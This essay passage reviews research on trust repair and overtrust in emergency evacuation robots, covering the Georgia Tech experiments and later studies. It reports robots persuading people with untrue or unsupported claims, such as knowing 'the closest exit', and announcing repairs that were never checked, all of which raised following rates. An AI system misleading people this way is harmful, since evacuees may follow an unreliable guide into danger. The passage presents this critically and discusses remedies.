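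By contrast, on the reconstructed counts, the late apology and promise of 2015 together differ from no message by about 1.1 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The difference from the blank speech bubble, which is the fairer comparison, is about 0.7. Even if the 2015 experiment was among the 22, it could not have moved the average far, because its 319 participants would make up only about 8% of the total. The abstract of the meta-analysis reports differences between kinds of message but nothing about timing.

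Timing could explain part of the contrast. The early messages in the 2015 study had almost no effect compared with the blank bubble, so the average effect of many early messages would also be small. But in experiments with repeated tasks, such as Nagy's coin game and the hospital deliveries, a message that follows one failure also comes shortly before the next decision. If timing were the full explanation, those messages should have worked well.

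Repetition may matter more. The evacuation robot made one mistake and asked for one decision, so people had no chance to find its apology hollow. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) summarizes experiments in which a warehouse robot repeatedly presented the wrong boxes. After three such mistakes, no apology, denial, explanation or promise had fully restored people's view of its ability or integrity. But in the experiment that measured trust after each mistake, repair messages made a significant difference only after the second, so their effect did not simply decline with repetition.

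How researchers measure trust may also make a difference. A rating on a seven-point scale can shift slightly without any change in behavior, but someone choosing between two exits must take one or the other. If many people in the simulated fire were close to the threshold for following the robot in the Georgia Tech team's model, a small change in belief could have greatly changed how many followed it.

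Urgency may also contribute. When Nayyar and Wagner removed the alarm and the countdown, the late message lost most of its advantage over the early one. If few of the 22 pooled studies put people under that kind of pressure, one would expect a small average.

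## The evacuation of a real building and the problem of too much trust

In their 2015 paper, Robinette and colleagues said they would next test trust repair with a real robot. Such a test needs people who have lost trust in the robot, and Robinette expected plenty of them. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) quotes him as saying he had thought "we'd have to do something to prove the robot was trustworthy."

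Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Howard and Wagner published the physical study as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The participants, mostly college students, received $10 each and did not know that an emergency was coming. A four-wheeled robot with two pointing arms and a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of them to a conference room, while a hidden researcher controlled it. The robot went straight there for 13 people, but for another 13 it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

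Participants closed the door, read an article and completed a survey. Meanwhile, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. People who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up, pointing toward an unfamiliar back exit. Unlike the door they had come in by, this exit had no exit sign.

All 26 followed the robot. In the online simulation, only 24% had followed after a detour without a repair message, and the best message had raised that to 79%. The physical robot made no apology or promise, and everyone still followed it, so there was no loss for a message to repair. The rate after a detour comes from only 13 people, but even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval is about 75%. According to Ubergizmo (2016), 30 people took part, but the 26 leave out two whom the researchers excluded for unrelated reasons and two who stayed in the room.

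The team then looked for a failure bad enough to stop people from following the robot, using 16 more participants in three exploratory groups. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. In another, it stayed in one place. In the last, it pointed toward a dark room with no visible exit. Wagner's slides list five people in the immobilized-robot group and six in the dark-room group, which leaves five of the study's 42 participants in the broken-robot group.

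In the WUSF interview *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?*, Robinette gave the combined results for all 42 participants. Subtracting the results for the original 26 leaves those for the exploratory groups.

| Group | People | Followed the robot | Stood by it | Went to the front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuitous | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
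| Three exploratory groups | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |

Wagner and colleagues later reported that 27 of 29 people "followed or stood by the robot" after a failure, and that all 13 people followed it when there had been no failure. The 29 were the circuitous group plus the 16 exploratory participants. By Robinette's count, 26 of the 29 followed or stood by the robot, one fewer than in the later account, and 24 (83%) actually followed it.

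Wagner's group has since found similarly high rates of people following robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), they set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. Following a robot isn't overtrust in itself, since the robot may deserve trust, but the 2016 result is troubling because people had just seen the robot fail.

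### Why people followed

Most participants said they had recognized the robot's earlier mistake, but they may have thought it irrelevant to an evacuation. A robot that is bad at finding conference rooms may still be able to find the exits, and this one had a sign that identified it as an emergency robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot". But the online robot also had emergency signs, and most people there abandoned it after a detour.

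Another possibility is that participants did not believe in the danger. Several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke without feeling in immediate danger. Wagner's slides also report low scores for realism. Someone who feels safe loses little by following a robot out of politeness or to finish the study. Wagner and colleagues replied that people followed whether or not they found the emergency realistic. That is weak evidence against the explanation, because nearly everyone followed, which left few non-followers whose survey answers could be compared with the rest.

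The survey most directly supports an explanation based on attention. Many participants had not noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues cited earlier research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions, and they suggested that adrenaline may fix attention on the most obvious route. Participants might then never have considered an alternative. Still, they had walked in through the front door shortly before, so they knew another way out even if they missed the sign.

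Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that the researchers also suspected the robot had become an "authority figure". Wagner said that people seem to overestimate what robots know. People may also defer more to a robot that is physically present. In an experiment that Wagner and colleagues cite, people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video. In another, a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway.

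That last result is hard to call trust. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) suggests that people in danger may follow a robot partly to shift responsibility for a bad outcome onto it, which would not require much faith in it either. When the 2016 researchers asked about trust directly, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, which is why Wagner and colleagues were wary of such answers.

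This conflicts with the team's risk model, in which a visible failure should raise a person's estimate of the risk and make them less willing to follow. Wagner and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that the decision to trust "is not as simple as our framework describes". They left open whether trust was involved. If participants never compared the robot with another way out, their choice did not meet the model's own conditions for a trust decision. The results would then not contradict the model, but the model would not apply to the kind of emergency for which the team developed the robot.

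Later work has tried to separate the explanations. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which a robot first encourages participants to wander freely and tells them they can use any visible exit. It then makes two navigation errors. During a simulated shooting, it tries to lead them past nearby exits to a distant one close to the shooter. Participants should not think the experiment requires them to follow it, and eye tracking can record whether they see the exits. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), Wagner and others write that the effects of people's attitudes to automation, the reason for the emergency and the robot's human likeness "remain speculative".

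### When a successful repair does harm

Robinette told Georgia Tech that the team "absolutely didn't expect this." Wagner thought the more important question might now be "how to prevent them from trusting these robots too much." That concern changes what counts as a good repair message. In the 2015 experiment, a message counted as successful if more people followed the robot, so even the untrue claim about the closer exit counted as a success.

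Whether regaining people's trust helps them depends on how reliable the robot is. In the team's idealized fire, a person loses 20 by following a robot that fails and 5 by searching alone. If the robot is right 90% of the time, a follower loses 2 on average, so each person whose trust it regains is better off by 3. If smoke then obscures its camera and it is right only 40% of the time, the average loss rises to 12, and each person whose trust it regains is worse off by 7.

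The table applies this to 100 people who have seen the robot make a detour, using the 2015 following rates of 24% and 79% only as an illustration.

| Robot is right | Total loss, no message | Total loss, late promise | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 428 | 263 | 165 less |
| 40% of the time | 668 | 1,053 | 385 more |

The promise is equally persuasive in both rows because nothing connects it to the robot's condition. A robot that always made the promise would do more good than harm only if it were in the better condition more than 70% of the time. The required percentage is higher when people have a good alternative. If a marked door nearby reduced the loss for leaving alone from 5 to 1, the robot would have to be right more than 95% of the time to be worth following, unless it had information about the fire that people lacked.

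If nearly everyone follows the robot anyway, as in the real building, a promise can do little good or harm. One hundred people following the 40% robot would lose 1,200 in total, compared with 500 if they all searched alone. A message that persuaded them to search alone would save 700.

Silence isn't always right, though. The 90% robot loses most of its potential followers after one detour in the simulation, and those people would be safer if it regained their trust. People can also trust a robot too little when others are heading elsewhere. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues had a simulated robot lead online participants in a figure eight around office cubicles. When the emergency began, a crowd of animated characters ran toward one exit while the robot pointed the other way, to an exit equally far away.

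In an earlier experiment with the same setup and no message, 12% of participants followed the robot and 78% followed the crowd. The new experiment tested four messages, with about 60 people for each.

| What the robot's message added to "would you like to follow me" | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

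Only the last two messages did significantly better than no message. With the claim about the closest exit, the robot drew almost as many people as the crowd did. But the layout did not support this claim or the similar one in 2015. Nayyar and colleagues warned that explanations may lead people to trust robots too much, and that even empty or incorrect ones may influence them. The evidence on empty explanations is weaker, since "because I am a robot" did not differ significantly from either no message or a plain request.

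In a second experiment, a longer message described the emergency and how the robot could find an unblocked exit. People were no more likely to follow the robot after this message than after the short claim about the closest exit (39% compared with 42%), and the evacuation took about 7.5 seconds longer. A robot therefore has little time during a fire to explain in detail how reliable it is.

### Tying trust to evidence

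One remedy is for the robot to say what has changed since its mistake, as some messages in the earlier experiments did. In one apology, for example, the robot said it had fixed its camera. Such a statement helps people judge the robot only if a check has already confirmed the repair. In the simulated hospital deliveries, the robots' success rate stayed the same whatever fixes they announced, so people could not rely on the announcements.

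Apologies without any such evidence can also raise people's opinion of a robot's work. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks and counted stock. After a failed delivery, average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 on a 100-point scale. The robot then showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, regaining 44% of the loss. After a failed count, trust regained 38% of the loss.

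Most of the recovery was in ratings of the robot's warmth. Ratings of its competence also rose after the failed delivery, from the low 50s to the low 60s, although the robot had done nothing since then except apologize. Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery could be because bad impressions ordinarily fade. The share of participants who would have given the robot another chance was 90% after one failure and 63% after two.

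Naderi and colleagues recommend that after two consecutive errors a robot start showing its work, asking a person to confirm before it continues, or handing the task to a safer system. For inspection tasks, they suggest displaying a photograph, a time stamp and a confidence score. They did not test any of these measures. Confirmation is better suited to a brick count, which a worker can check quickly, than to an evacuation, where the person following the robot may have no way to check its route. Someone outside the smoke with access to the building's sensors might be able to check it.

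People would also weigh confidence scores against their own experience. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day they chose between an excursion and a dull trip to check on the cat. As the robot kept working, trust rose and people checked less, until it failed on three consecutive days in the fourth week. Other users' reports and a demonstration of the robot's skills had little or only temporary influence. A displayed reliability figure might be no more effective after weeks without a failure.

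The most direct remedy is for an unfit robot to discourage people from following it. The 2016 paper concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", according to The Christian Science Monitor. Robinette told WUSF that a robot should tell people when it has made a mistake and whether they should trust it in the future. This is in tension with the 2015 advice to delay an apology until the next decision. An early admission may win back few followers, but people can use it to look for another exit or ask for help before they need it.

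The exploratory groups suggest that an early warning is not enough. Some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken, and the researchers found that only errors during the emergency deterred people from following it. The groups were tiny, but their results favor giving a warning when the alarm sounds, perhaps by switching off the robot's lights and lowering its arms. Holbrook and colleagues included something similar in their virtual-reality design, where the robot announces that there is an emergency and powers down, as a baseline for what people do without a robot's advice.

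More adaptive remedies are still research goals. Penn State's *CAREER* describes a project, running until May 2027, to build robots that recognize when an evacuee trusts them too much and adjust their commands and explanations accordingly. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) is more cautious: it notes that guidance can help disoriented people, but cites overtrust, along with legal and ethical concerns, as a reason for robots to keep out of evacuees' way instead of leading them.
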